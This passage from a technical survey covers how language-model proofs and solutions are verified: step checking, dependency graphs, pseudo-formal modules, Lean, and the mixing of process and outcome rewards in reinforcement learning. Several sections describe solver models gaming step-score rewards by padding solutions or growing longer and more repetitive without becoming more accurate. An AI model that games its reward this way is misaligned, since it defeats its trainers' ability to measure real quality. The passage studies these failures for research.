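However, replacing GPT-4o's premises with the reference ones had little effect on PARC's overall accuracy, which rose from 76.5% to 76.8% on MATH and changed by at most 3.5 points on the other datasets. One likely reason is that the question is always available, and many steps in these short solutions can be checked from the question and the step itself.

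Liu and colleagues measured the effect of incorrect graphs on 446 questions for which Llama-3.1-70B had drawn at least one arrow incorrectly. When they used the arrows to calculate how likely each possible answer was, the answers' F1 was 0.599 with the model's arrows and 0.657 with the reference arrows. When they instead included the arrows in the prompt and let the model answer freely, the mistakes made almost no difference. An incorrect graph therefore seems most harmful when a program follows the arrows mechanically, as PARC's traversal does.

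## Checking proofs in blocks arranged by dependency

Finding the exact premises of a step matters less if the verifier checks larger pieces of an argument and sees more context than each piece needs. *Graph of Verification* (GoV; Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lets the user choose the size of the pieces. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026), a language model instead rewrites the proof into pieces that state their own premises.

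### Choosing the unit and its context

GoV involves two design choices. The first is the size of each unit to be checked, which can be a single statement, such as one addition, or a block of related statements, such as a paragraph or a lemma with its proof. The second is how much context the model gets with each unit, from the direct premises alone to everything that has already passed verification. PARC uses single steps with minimal context. If one block covers the entire solution, GoV becomes ordinary whole-solution checking.

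Fang and colleagues recommend small units and minimal context for formal calculations. For prose, they recommend larger blocks and fuller context, because models often fail to identify the exact premises.

GoV uses a dependency graph without cycles to order the units so that every premise comes before the conclusions that rely on it. A unit passes only if all its premises have passed and the model judges that it follows from them. Checking stops at the first failure.

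In one worked example, Mario needs snowshoes for six dogs with four legs each, at 12 dollars a pair. The solution counts 24 legs, gives 24 pairs as the number he needs, and arrives at 288 dollars. GoV accepts the leg count but rejects the pair count, because a pair covers two legs. The correct cost is 144 dollars. The same model accepts every step when it reads the whole solution at once.

The plan for this example ends with another check, in which the model is given the problem and the final conclusion and must judge whether the problem has been fully answered. For √(x + 3) = x − 3, it would check whether "x = 1 or x = 6" is the answer. Substituting both numbers would rule out 1, so this check could catch a mistake that no single line reveals. But if the solver had dropped 1 without giving a reason, the check would pass, since "x = 6" is right. To find that gap, the model would need to check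 whether the verified lines prove the answer.

This last check appears only in the worked examples. GoV's algorithm and the prompts for the experiments leave it out, so the results below don't measure its effect.

### Local faults in long calculations

Fang and colleagues argue that a model reading a long solution in one pass has too much to keep track of and overlooks local faults. They tested this with number triangles. A program picks N four-digit numbers, adds each neighbouring pair to form the next row, and repeats this until one number remains. With eight starting numbers, this takes 28 additions. They generated 500 triangles of each size and gave each triangle a 50% chance of having one digit of one sum changed.

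GoV checked every addition in a separate call. The table compares its F1 with that of a single call that read the whole calculation.

| Model | One addition: whole calculation | One addition: GoV | 28 additions: whole calculation | 28 additions: GoV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 82.3 | 97.1 | 51.5 | 70.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 97.1 | 99.0 | 62.9 | 86.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 100.0 | 99.8 | 56.3 | 91.4 |
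| Qwen2.5-72B | 99.6 | 98.7 | 49.5 | 98.1 |

The largest model could check one addition almost perfectly, but its score halved when it had to check 28 at once. It was instructed to examine each equation, and it appeared to do so in its written reasoning. This is good evidence that these 2024 models miss local errors in long calculations.

The test contains no global flaws, though, and GoV would miss an obvious one because its prompt for this task shows the model a single equation without the row above. Suppose a solver correctly writes 22218 + 21091 = 43309, then copies the result into the next row as 43209 and adds it correctly to 42110. Both equations are true, so GoV would accept them. A model given the whole calculation could compare the two rows.

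### GoV on ProcessBench

Fang and colleagues treated each paragraph of the written solutions in ProcessBench as a block and gave the model all earlier paragraphs as context. The table shows F1 scores. The PARC figures come from its researchers' public reply to reviewers, which doesn't cover OlympiadBench.

| Model and problems | Whole solution | PARC | GoV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 47.3 | 47.0 | 58.0 |
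| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH | 34.6 | 43.3 | 55.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, GSM8K | 59.8 | 70.0 | 78.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, MATH | 49.4 | 66.5 | 72.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, OlympiadBench | 35.9 | – | 65.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, GSM8K | 75.6 | 74.1 | 80.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, MATH | 60.7 | 66.5 | 75.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, OlympiadBench | 48.9 | – | 62.2 |

Greater strictness explains some of these gains, but how much depends on the model. On OlympiadBench, Qwen2.5-32B with GoV located the first error in 55.0% of flawed solutions, up from 22.4%, but passed 79.9% of sound solutions, down from 90.0%. Llama-3.3-70B located the first error in 57.0% of flawed solutions, up from 30.9%, but passed only 64.6% of sound ones, down from 90.0%. Llama's F1 rose by more than 14 points, although the average of its two percentages barely changed.

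This experiment makes no real use of the dependency graph. The model checks the paragraphs in the order they were written and sees the problem, the earlier paragraphs and the current one, the same information a PRM receives. The results therefore support checking each paragraph in its own call, but they provide little evidence on whether arranging the checks by dependency helps. By contrast, whole-proof judging gave more correct verdicts in Mahdavi and colleagues' comparison, but the judge didn't have to locate the first error.

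GoV also uses more compute than reading each solution once: 3.6 times as much for the GSM8K solutions and 9.5 times as much for the number triangles. A trained PRM can still be better on easy problems. Skywork-PRM-7B scored 70.8 on GSM8K, compared with 58.0 for GoV with a model of the same size, but GoV was slightly ahead on MATH and far ahead on OlympiadBench.

### Rewriting a proof into modules

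A paragraph in an ordinary proof often relies on assumptions that the writer stated much earlier or not at all. In the pseudo-formal proofs of Barkallah and colleagues, each module has explicit premises, a conclusion and a proof. The modules use ordinary mathematical language, so they can still cite known theorems or use standard techniques.

The incomplete proof that n² + n is always even could become two modules:

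| Module | Premise | Conclusion | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposition 1 | n is an even integer | n² + n is even | Write n = 2k. Then n² + n = 2(2k² + k). |
| Theorem | n is an integer | n² + n is even | This follows from Proposition 1. |

Proposition 1 is correct, but it requires n to be even, while the theorem does not. A model checking the theorem can detect this mismatch, and the omitted case is now an error in a one-line proof. Checking modules separately can catch some global flaws because the links between parts of the argument have their own modules.

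Two structures connect the modules. A dependency graph has an arrow from each module to the ones whose conclusions it uses, and it can't contain cycles, which rules out circular support. A separate hierarchy records which modules lie inside others and inherit their assumptions, so a temporary assumption such as "Suppose n is even" applies only within one module and its submodules. Each module has at most one parent, so it can't inherit conflicting assumptions from different parents.

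### The block-wise algorithm

For competition proofs, the procedure works as follows:

1. A language model rewrites the proof. It then compares each module with the original and tries again if it finds a discrepancy, up to a total of three attempts.
2. The model checks each module in a separate call. It sees the module, the assumptions the module inherits, and the statements of any modules it cites. It takes the cited conclusions as correct but must confirm that their premises hold.
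3. In another call, a calibrator compares the reported errors with the original proof. It discards those that are trivial or that the rewriting introduced, then gives a verdict.
4. The system repeats the process several times and rejects the proof if any run finds an error, as in the pessimistic verification of Huang and colleagues.

In one proof for the 2024 IMO, an early proposition shows that a set S can't contain both a number and its negative. A later lemma uses this as if it meant that all nonzero elements of S have the same sign. The set {1, −2} satisfies the first claim but not the second. The model found the mistake when it had the proposition and the lemma's proof side by side.

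If every module check is right, the whole proof is right, for the same reason that a chain of valid steps proves its conclusion.

Barkallah and colleagues also prove a limit on how much text each check needs. Suppose the text of each module is at most L characters long and the hierarchy is at most D levels deep. A module can inherit assumptions from at most D others. It can cite at most L, since naming each one takes at least one character. The text for one check is therefore at most a constant times

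L(L + D + 1),

regardless of how many modules the proof contains. The text for a whole-proof check, by contrast, grows with the proof.

This bound is very loose. With L = 2,000 and D = 3, it allows about 4 million characters, far more than most complete proofs contain. Real modules cite only a few others, and in the experiments on competition problems, the average text per check did not grow with the length of the proof. The theorem also doesn't show that shorter checks catch more errors. That claim relies on other research in which models did worse as their input got longer.

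### Results on competition and research proofs

Barkallah and colleagues compared the method with having the same model read the original proof in a single call. They ran both methods repeatedly and pooled the errors from all runs.

| Dataset | Material | Error labels | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard2Verify | 200 AI-written solutions to competition problems | Expert labels on each step | GPT-5.4 mini |
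| ArxivMathGradingBench | 100 mathematics papers with mistakes that their authors later reported | 109 locations | GPT-5.4 mini |
| FirstProofGradingBench | 16 AI-written solutions to research problems, three of them sound | 24 errors that referees described | GPT-5.5 |

On *Hard2Verify*, both methods caught about 90% of the wrong steps after eight runs, but pseudo-formalization wrongly flagged 28% fewer steps per proof. It also rejected more of the flawed solutions, though its precision on whole solutions wasn't consistently higher.

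The research papers were harder. Even after eight runs, both methods missed roughly 40% of the known errors. Pseudo-formalization found more of the known errors and made fewer reports that matched none of them. Some of those unmatched reports may have been correct, since the authors had disclosed only certain mistakes. A report counted as a match if it gave the right location, whatever fault it described. In one paper, the proof of a lemma left out one of the two equations that define a set, and a verifier that named this lemma would get credit even if it described a different fault.

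FirstProofGradingBench requires the verifier to identify the specific errors in a proof. In a single run, pseudo-formalization found 66% of the errors and the single reading found 54%, a difference of about three errors. Precision was nearly the same, at 77% and 76%. GPT-5.5 also decided which reports matched the referees' descriptions. The researchers reviewed eight of the matches it had accepted and disagreed with two. The result is encouraging but could easily change with more proofs or human judges.

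Each run of pseudo-formalization cost about nine times as much as a single reading on *Hard2Verify* and ten times as much on the research papers. To test whether the extra calls explained the gain, the researchers had the model judge each original step of the *Hard2Verify* solutions in a separate call, with the full solution in view. This took about nine calls per solution, close to the number of module checks. This method raised fewer false alarms but needed six repetitions to catch as many wrong steps as one reading of the whole solution, so splitting the work into more calls is not enough to explain the gain.

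Rewriting the proofs helped even without separate module checks. A model that checked the original and rewritten proofs together in one call did better than one given only the original. The full method did better still. But when the calibrator had to accept every error reported by the module checks, results fell below those of the single reading, so the module checks evidently produce many false alarms.

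The step-by-step version had no calibrator, which complicates the comparison. In the experiments on competition solutions and research papers, the calibrator read the complete original and could add errors that the module checks had missed. Some of the gain may come from this second reading. Adding the same calibrator to the step-by-step version would help separate its effect from that of checking in modules. On FirstProofGradingBench, the calibrator could only confirm or discard reported errors, so the additional errors there must have come from earlier checks. The researchers did not sort the errors into local and global ones.

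### Whether the rewriting hides faults

Language models often fill gaps when they restate an argument. If the rewriter added a module for odd n to the proof about n² + n, every module would pass and the rewrite would hide the original fault. The instructions forbid such repairs, and the comparison with the original checks for added arguments, omitted content and claims that have become stronger or weaker. For the research problems, the rewriter must write "None" as the proof of any step that the original merely asserts. The module checker then judges whether the gap is routine, and it may accept a serious omission if it can generate a justification itself.

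The same model rewrites the proof and compares the rewrite with the original, so it may miss repairs it made along the way. If the last permitted attempt still contains a discrepancy, the system uses it anyway. Removing the comparison reduced performance on *Hard2Verify* only slightly. This could mean that the first rewrites were mostly faithful, or that the comparison missed many of the changes that mattered.

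The calibrator is better at catching faults that the rewriting introduces than faults that the rewriting hides by repairing them. If a module omits a line from the original proof, the checker may report a gap, and the calibrator can find the missing line in the original. If the rewriting repairs a fault in the original, the checker may report nothing for the calibrator to examine.

Barkallah and colleagues don't report how often the rewriting silently repaired errors, but the FirstProofGradingBench results suggest a rough limit. The system rewrote each proof once and reused that version for every run, and the calibrator couldn't add errors. Repeated runs found 71% of the 24 known errors, so if the automatic matching was accurate, the rewriting can have hidden at most 29%, or about seven. The module checks may have missed some of those seven for other reasons. Mathematicians could measure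 silent repairs directly by planting errors in proofs and counting how many survive the rewriting.

The rewriting can also hide a mismatch with the question. If the theorem in the square-root example became "any solution is 1 or 6", every module would be correct. For FirstProofGradingBench, the researchers therefore added a check that compares the original problem with the rewritten theorem and its proof, looking for extra assumptions, weaker conclusions and missing cases. The single-reading method had a similar check, so the difference between the two methods' scores doesn't show how many errors the added check caught.

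### What formal proof checking guarantees

The proof assistant Lean accepts a step only if fixed logical rules allow it, and a theorem only if nothing remains to prove. It rejects a proof that omits a case or relies on two lemmas that depend on each other. If every step passes, the steps prove the theorem as formally stated.

Lean can also reject a good argument because of a small gap. In an example from *From Sorry to QED* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a language model had to prove that if f is an odd function on [−1, 1] with a continuous derivative, the integral of f² is at most the integral of (f′)². The model wrote a Lean proof with a sound outline but failed to justify two elementary facts, including f(0) = 0, so Lean rejected it.

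The MathEye system replaces each failed passage with "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, and has Lean check the rest. It then uses a dependency graph to choose which missing facts to ask a mathematician about. In the example, confirming one lemma removes the need to ask about the two elementary facts. MathEye completed 28 of 30 problems, while five automated systems together completed 9. However, the confirmed facts are assumptions, so the guarantee holds only if the mathematician is right about them.

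Full formalization is often impractical for new research. Barkallah and colleagues note that formal libraries lack much of modern mathematics, and that formalizing a research result can take experts months or years. They present pseudo-formalization as an alternative, though it lacks Lean's guarantee of correctness.

Lean can still certify a proof of the wrong statement, as *FaithSieve* warns. It would accept a formal version of the square-root argument as a proof of "if x satisfies the equation, then x is 1 or 6". It would reject any proof of "x satisfies the equation if and only if x is 1 or 6", because that statement is false. A person therefore has to compare the formal statement, including its definitions, with the original question, which is usually much less work than checking the proof.

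Much AI-written mathematics has no formal proof yet. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company provided Lean proofs for many of them and warned that some results without one could contain errors. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a formal version. On October 7, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts after someone found a sign error in a proof, and revised fourteen others.

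## Combining step scores with final-answer signals

When a problem has a known answer, a program can compare it with the solver's answer using very little computation. A mismatch shows that the argument went wrong somewhere, even if every step looked acceptable. Step scores may help locate the error, but they are less reliable. Several groups have tried to get the benefits of both, either by changing how a PRM scores a sequence of steps or by including both signals in the reward for the solving model.

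### Training on pairs of steps

Lee and colleagues found that PRMs often reject solutions that contain an error but still reach the right answer. *Towards Hierarchical Multi-Step Reward Models for Enhanced Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Hierarchical Reward Model (HRM), a PRM designed to recognise when a later step repairs an earlier one. HRM trains on each individual step and on each pair of consecutive steps merged into one, so a five-step solution gives five ordinary examples and four merged ones. If a solver writes 7 × 8 = 54 and corrects it to 56 in the next step, the first step is a negative example and the merged pair is a positive one.

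Wang and colleagues derived the labels for merged pairs from the existing PRM800K step labels, without having annotators judge the pairs. Each pair gets the label of its second step, with "neutral" counted as negative. When the first step is wrong, the pair is therefore positive if the second step corrects the mistake, but also if it ignores the mistake and does something else that is valid. The merged labels add no information about how steps fit together, so if the annotators overlooked a contradiction between two steps, the merged label doesn't reflect it either.

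At test time, HRM scores one step at a time, like any other PRM. The merged examples may change how it scores a step that follows an error, but it doesn't revise the earlier step's score.

In the main test, a 72-billion-parameter model proposed N candidates for each step in solving problems from PRM800K, and the reward model chose one. As N rose from 2 to 24, accuracy with an ordinary PRM fell from 70.0% to 57.7%, while accuracy with HRM rose from 72.2% to 80.0%. An ORM reached 63.3% at N = 24, but it chose among complete solutions, so its accuracy isn't directly comparable. These accuracies are all multiples of 1/90, which suggests that the test had about 90 problems and that HRM and the PRM differed by 20 problems at N = 24.

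The gap was smaller when Wang and colleagues trained both models on automatic labels. With 512 candidates per step, HRM led 73.6% to 68.8% on 500 MATH problems and 92.6% to 91.8% on GSM8K, but it had about 30% more training examples. Wang and colleagues suggest that merging reduces the effect of arbitrary step boundaries, which could improve the scores without teaching the model about repairs. They measured only final answers, so their results can't distinguish between the two explanations.

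### Tracking whether the argument is still valid

Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, model repairs explicitly. In their method, RSP, the argument is in one of two states after each step: valid, or containing an unresolved error. For step t, the model estimates a break probability αₜ, the chance that the step makes a valid argument invalid, and a repair probability βₜ, the chance that it makes an invalid argument valid again. If pₜ is the probability that the argument is valid after step t, then

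pₜ = pₜ₋₁(1 − αₜ) + (1 − pₜ₋₁)βₜ,

starting from p₀ = 1. The table applies this rule to a problem about seven boxes of eight pens, with two possible third steps and made-up probabilities.

| Step | Break | Repair | Probability valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The number of pens is 7 × 8. | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.95 |
| 2. 7 × 8 = 54. | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| 3, with correction. That should be 56, so there are 56 pens. | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
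| 3, without correction. So there are 54 pens. | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.11 |

If an ordinary PRM scored the corrected solution's steps 0.95, 0.10 and 0.95, the product of the scores would be 0.09 and the minimum 0.10, so neither would give credit for the correction. RSP equals the product when every repair probability is zero.

Gan and colleagues trained RSP on a fifth of PRM800K and a larger set of solutions labelled only by outcome. Step labels train the probability after each labelled step, while outcome labels directly train only the final one. Because the final probability depends on all the earlier ones, an outcome label also affects what the model learns about earlier steps. In the example, a small change in p₂ changes p₃ by a factor of 1 − α₃ − β₃. That factor is 0.93 when step 3 doesn't correct step 2 and 0.15 when it does, so the outcome label has much less influence on the model's estimate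 for step 2 after a correction.

RSP helped most in beam search, where the solver extends several partial solutions at once and the PRM's scores determine which to keep. With the widest search, RSP reached 79.8% on MATH problems, compared with 75.6% for a PRM that also used both kinds of label but scored each step separately. In best-of-N selection, RSP averaged 74.4%, barely ahead of the Qwen PRM at 74.1% and a model trained only on outcomes at 73.9%.

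The ProcessBench results are more relevant to catching flaws, because experts labelled the errors. RSP scored 65.8 there, compared with 58.3 when trained on step labels alone and 56.2 when trained on outcome labels alone. Outcome labels seem to help a PRM locate errors as well as choose answers. Part of the gain may come from more training data, but the score fell to 61.8 when Gan and colleagues kept the data and stopped outcome labels from influencing earlier steps. Setting the repair probability to zero reduced the score by only 1.3 points.

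The repair probabilities may be less trustworthy than the break probabilities, because annotators rarely labelled steps after an error. The model must learn about repairs largely from solutions that looked wrong partway through but reached the right answer. If two slips cancel, the outcome label trains the model to treat the second slip as a repair. Gan and colleagues reduced this risk by using outcome data that a language model had already filtered for reliability.

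A single state also can't represent two separate errors. If a proof assumes without reason that n is even and later makes an arithmetic slip, correcting the slip doesn't make the argument valid. RSP doesn't record which errors remain, so it depends on the underlying model to give that correction a low repair probability.

### Adding the two rewards

In reinforcement learning, the simplest combination is a weighted sum,

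R = λ · P + (1 − λ) · O,

where P is the average step score, from 0 to 1, and O is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose λ is 0.8. A fluent wrong solution with an average step score of 0.95 earns 0.76. A terse right solution whose steps average 0.60 earns 0.48 + 0.20 = 0.68, so training favours the wrong one. In general, this happens when the wrong solution's step score is higher by more than (1 − λ)/λ, which is impossible if λ is 0.5 or less.

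Keeping the weight low doesn't fix this, because of how training uses the rewards. In GRPO, a common method, the solving model writes a group of solutions to each problem. Each solution's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes solutions with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. With an outcome-only reward, if one of four solutions is right, its advantage is 1.73 and the others have −0.58. If all four are wrong, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from that problem.

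If a small bonus for step scores is added, four wrong solutions might receive 0.72, 0.56, 0.56 and 0.56 from the bonus alone. Dividing by the small standard deviation gives the first an advantage of 1.73, the same as if it had been the only right answer. On problems that the solver always gets wrong, training therefore rewards whichever solutions the PRM scores highest.

In *Beyond Correctness*, Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested a blend that added 0.8 times the average step score to the outcome reward. With that weight, a wrong solution can't outscore a right one, yet training on the blend did worse than training on the outcome reward alone with all three solving models. The solver's responses grew longer and more repetitive, which raised its step scores but not its accuracy.

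Combining the two rewards can work, however. Cheng, Li and colleagues, in a post about their PURE method, report 49.3% accuracy with step rewards alone, 48.3% with outcome rewards alone and 53.3% with both. Adding a tenth as much outcome reward prevented most of the exploitation they had seen with step rewards. The combination may have worked because PURE values each step at the lowest score from that step onward, so a solver can't increase its reward by adding easy steps.

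### Centring the scores of wrong solutions

*Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) describes PROGRS, a method that adds a multiple of each solution's step score to the usual advantage calculated from outcomes. If a solution is wrong, PROGRS first subtracts the average step score of all the wrong solutions in the group from that solution's step score.

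Suppose a group has one right solution with a step score of 0.60 and three wrong ones with scores of 0.95, 0.70 and 0.45, which average 0.70. The table shows the advantages if the step scores have a weight of 1.

| Solution | From the outcome | With raw step score | With centred step score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 0.60 | 1.73 | 2.33 | 2.33 |
| Wrong, 0.95 | −0.58 | 0.37 | −0.33 |
| Wrong, 0.70 | −0.58 | 0.12 | −0.58 |
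| Wrong, 0.45 | −0.58 | −0.13 | −0.83 |

Training on raw scores would make two of the three wrong solutions more likely, whereas centring the scores makes all three less likely, with the smallest drop for the most fluent one.

Rezaei Ravari and colleagues give a real example in which the task is to find the maximum of (wx + xy + yz)/(w² + x² + y² + z²) for positive numbers. The solver assumes that all four variables are equal at the maximum and gets 3/4, but the true maximum is (1 + √5)/4, or about 0.81. The rest of the solution is orderly, and the solution as a whole received a step score of 0.736. The wrong answer revealed the false assumption, which the step scores had largely failed to reflect. The wrong solutions in the group had an average step score of 0.643, so centring reduced this solution's bonus to 0.093.

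Centring doesn't help if every solution in the group is wrong. The outcome advantages are then all zero, so solutions with above-average step scores get a positive advantage, including the one that assumed the variables were equal.

Rezaei Ravari and colleagues also argue that centring makes the average training update less noisy without changing it. That would be true if they subtracted the same amount from every solution, but they subtract it only from wrong ones, which also changes the average update by removing a general push towards wrong answers. This presumably explains why centring helps. Without it, accuracy on MATH problems fell from 74.9% to 67.8%, slightly below the 68.4% that outcome-only training reached with the same number of samples.

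PROGRS also has what the paper calls a coherence penalty, which divides the steps into groups of three and lowers a group's score if its step scores vary. Scores of 0.90, 0.90 and 0.90 stay at 0.90, while 0.99, 0.72 and 0.99, which have the same average, drop to about 0.77. Removing the penalty lowered results on MATH problems by three points. But it measures whether the PRM's confidence is steady, not whether the steps agree with each other, so two contradictory steps that both score 0.90 incur no penalty.

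### Using step scores only when every answer is wrong

*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) uses only the final-answer outcome when a group of sampled answers contains both right and wrong ones. It uses the PRM only when every answer in the group is wrong, which happens often. Before training, the paper's 1.5-billion-parameter model got every sample wrong on 45.6% of MATH problems, and after one pass of ordinary GRPO the share was still 39.9%.

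In those groups, VeriGate adds each step's score to the scores of all later steps. If the PRM scores three steps 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the sums are 1.9, 1.0 and 0.1. VeriGate then standardises the sums across all steps in the group, so that training can encourage a promising opening and discourage the step where the solution went wrong.

Agrawal and colleagues prove that a solver gains nothing by shifting or stretching all these sums equally, but the proof doesn't cover padding a single solution with extra steps. A solution with ten mediocre steps scoring 0.5 each starts with a sum of 5.0, while one with three good steps scoring 0.9 each starts with 2.7. Late steps also get smaller sums whatever their quality. Even so, the version with sums averaged 27.8% over six benchmarks, compared with 25.3% for the version that used each step's own score.

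The gate itself mattered more. Without it, the average was 21.7%, below ordinary GRPO's 24.8%. Training on the product of the step scores alone reduced the average to 10.0%. In another test, solutions from a model trained this way averaged 0.51 on the PRM used in training but only 0.03 on a different PRM. VeriGate's solutions averaged 0.20 and 0.14, respectively.

When some of the answers in a group are right, VeriGate doesn't use the PRM, so an unsound solution with the right answer gets the same advantage as a sound one.

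### Choosing solutions on which the signals agree

Ye and colleagues' method, PROF, uses step scores to choose which solutions to train on and bases the reward only on the final answer. If the solver writes 16 solutions, for example, PROF might keep eight, with the numbers of right and wrong ones as equal as possible. It keeps the right solutions with the highest average step scores. One version chooses the wrong solutions at random, and another keeps those with the lowest step scores.

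The aim is to avoid rewarding solutions that reach the right answer through invalid reasoning, like one that Ye and colleagues found for a coin puzzle. Four coins should weigh 1, 2, 3 and 5 grams, but one is counterfeit and has the wrong weight. The task is to find it in as few weighings as possible. The solution correctly answers that two weighings are needed, but it begins by weighing the 1- and 2-gram coins against the 3- and 5-gram coins. The second pair should be heavier even if all four coins are genuine, so the deductions that follow are invalid. A useful weighing would compare coins that should balance, such as 1 + 2 against 3.

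Claude, a general language model, judged 26.3% of the solutions that reached the right answer from an untrained 7-billion-parameter solver to be flawed. Dropping the half with the lowest step scores from the process reward model (PRM) removed 65.9% of the flawed solutions, only moderately better than the 50% or so that dropping half at random would have removed. This would lower the share of flawed solutions from 26% to about 18%.

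PROF's filter also removes no correct solutions when there are few of them. If only three of 16 solutions are correct, PROF keeps all three, however bad their reasoning.

The version that filters wrong solutions can even discard evidence of global flaws. Suppose a solver answers "1 and 6" to √(x + 3) = x − 3, and the PRM gives every line a high score. The outcome shows that the solution is wrong, but the step scores don't show why. The outcome adds the most information in cases like this, yet the filter tends to remove them because the two signals conflict. Mathematicians could examine the discarded solutions to see how many contain global flaws and how many contain ordinary errors that the PRM missed.

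Claude judged that 6% of the correct answers from the PROF-trained model had flawed reasoning, compared with 8% for the model trained only on outcomes. Ye and colleagues don't report how many answers this covers, and they acknowledge that Claude can't fully replace human judges. The difference is small, but it is the most direct evidence from any of these methods that step scores improved the reasoning behind correct answers.

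### Accuracy compared with outcome-only training

The table shows average accuracy on each study's own benchmarks, so only figures in the same row are comparable. The outcome-only column uses the strongest baseline, and the PROF figures are for the version that filters only correct solutions.

| Method | Solving model | Outcome only | With step scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROGRS | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 31.5% | 35.6% |
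| PROGRS | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 42.6% | 42.1% |
| VeriGate | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 26.6% | 27.8% |
| VeriGate | Qwen2.5-7B | 42.0% | 43.6% |
| PROF | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.2% | 40.2% |
| PROF | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.9% | 50.6% |
| PROF | Llama-3.2-3B | 23.6% | 25.4% |

Most of the gains are modest and tend to be smaller for larger solvers. PROGRS clearly led with the 1.5-billion-parameter model but not with the 7-billion one, where it gained on three benchmarks and lost on the other three. Filtering wrong solutions as well raised PROF's average to 51.7% with the larger Qwen model but lowered it to 22.7% with Llama.

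Agrawal and colleagues report gains of about 20% and 12% for VeriGate. These figures are averages of relative gains over ordinary GRPO, and relative gains make small improvements look large when the starting accuracy is low. For example, the larger model's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 6.67% to 10.00%, a 50% relative gain from solving one more problem out of 30.

Gan and colleagues combined RSP with VeriGate's gate. The combination averaged 65.4%, compared with 63.0% for outcome-only training. AIME accounts for the entire difference. On the other five benchmarks, outcome-only training averaged 70.9% and RSP averaged 70.7%.

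All these figures measure how many answers are right. Step scores may have raised accuracy by helping the solver learn from problems where outcomes give no signal, and this could happen whether or not the PRM can detect flaws in how steps fit together.

### Reward mixtures in a very small model

Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on GSM8K with five sets of weights for the weighted sum. They also had GPT-4o judge whether the reasoning was valid on 45 of the test problems, for models trained with three of those sets and for the untrained model.

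| Weight on steps | Right answers | Valid reasoning | Average difference from reference length |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 33.1% | 56% | 3.0 steps |
| 0 (outcome only) | 53.8% | 40% | 3.6 steps |
| 0.1 | 49.3% | – | – |
| 0.5 | 57.4% | – | – |
| 0.9 | 61.1% | 60% | 3.5 steps |
| 1 (steps only) | 63.7% | 22% | 6.5 steps |

Training on step rewards alone produced correct answers most often, but the reasoning was the least valid. GPT-4o often found contradictions in these solutions. Palandye and colleagues conclude that step rewards can encourage reasoning that is plausible locally but inconsistent as a whole. They claim in their abstract that step-only training gives more valid steps and more suitable lengths than outcome-only training, but their own measurements contradict this.

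The step reward helps explain the pattern. A program, not a PRM, computed it by comparing the solver's calculations with those in a reference solution. The reward was the share of steps that matched, with a penalty for solutions more than 1.5 times as long as the reference. A solution with four matching steps and a fifth that contradicts them would still earn 0.8. The reference calculations normally include the one that produces the final answer, so "steps only" contains some outcome information, which makes its high accuracy less surprising.

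The evidence about contradictions is weak. On 45 problems, the validity scores correspond to 10 valid solutions for step-only training, 18 for outcome-only training and 27 for the 0.9 mixture. The choice of problems can't explain a gap as large as the one between 10 and 27, but each setting had only one training run, and another run might give a different result. The step-only solutions were also longer, which gave GPT-4o more chances to report a contradiction that wasn't there. In Song and colleagues' tests with planted contradictions, GPT-4o rejected about 16% of the correct steps. Having people check the 45 solutions would settle whether the contradictions were real.

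A model this small may also contradict itself where a larger one would not. The study is best read as a warning that rewarding steps separately can produce inconsistent arguments, which a small weight on the final answer might prevent. It doesn't show how often current models produce such arguments.

### What the final answer can reveal

An outcome signal exposes a global flaw only if the flaw changes the answer. The square-root solution that drops 1 without giving a reason still earns the full reward.

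Ye and colleagues express this with a simple model. Suppose a share v of solutions are valid and reach the right answer, and each of the others reaches it by luck with probability e. The share of solutions that earn the reward is then

v + e(1 − v).

If v is 0.60 and e is 0.10, 64% of solutions earn the reward, and only 6% of those are unsound. On a hard problem where v is 0.05 and e is still 0.10, 14.5% earn it, and about two thirds of those are unsound. A right answer is therefore the weakest evidence of sound reasoning on the problems the solver finds hardest. The labels in ProcessBench fit this pattern, showing far more reasoning errors in solutions with right answers to olympiad-level problems than to grade-school ones. PROF's filter has fewer solutions with right answers to choose from on hard problems, but Ye and colleagues found especially large accuracy gains there.

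One remedy is to check the argument behind a right answer before rewarding it, as rubric rewards do. *PRIME*, a benchmark of 2,530 college-level problems in mathematics and engineering, tests how well verifiers judge whether a derivation supports its result. The verifiers tested often missed flaws. Training a 14-billion-parameter model with verifiers chosen by this test raised its accuracy by 8.3 points on AIME 2024 and 9.1 points on AIME 2025 compared with outcome-only training. These gains are also in final-answer accuracy, so they don't measure how much sounder the arguments became.

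Most proofs have no separate final answer to check. Since the task states the conclusion, an outcome check would accept every attempt that ends with it, including the proof about n² + n that treats only even n. Rezaei Ravari and colleagues suggest that methods like theirs could use a learned evaluator to label such attempts right or wrong. DeepSeekMath-V2's verifier could be that evaluator, but PROGRS, VeriGate and PROF all rely on the outcome being more trustworthy than the step scores. If the evaluator accepts the proof with the missing case, PROGRS and VeriGate will reward it as correct, and PROF may select it for training.
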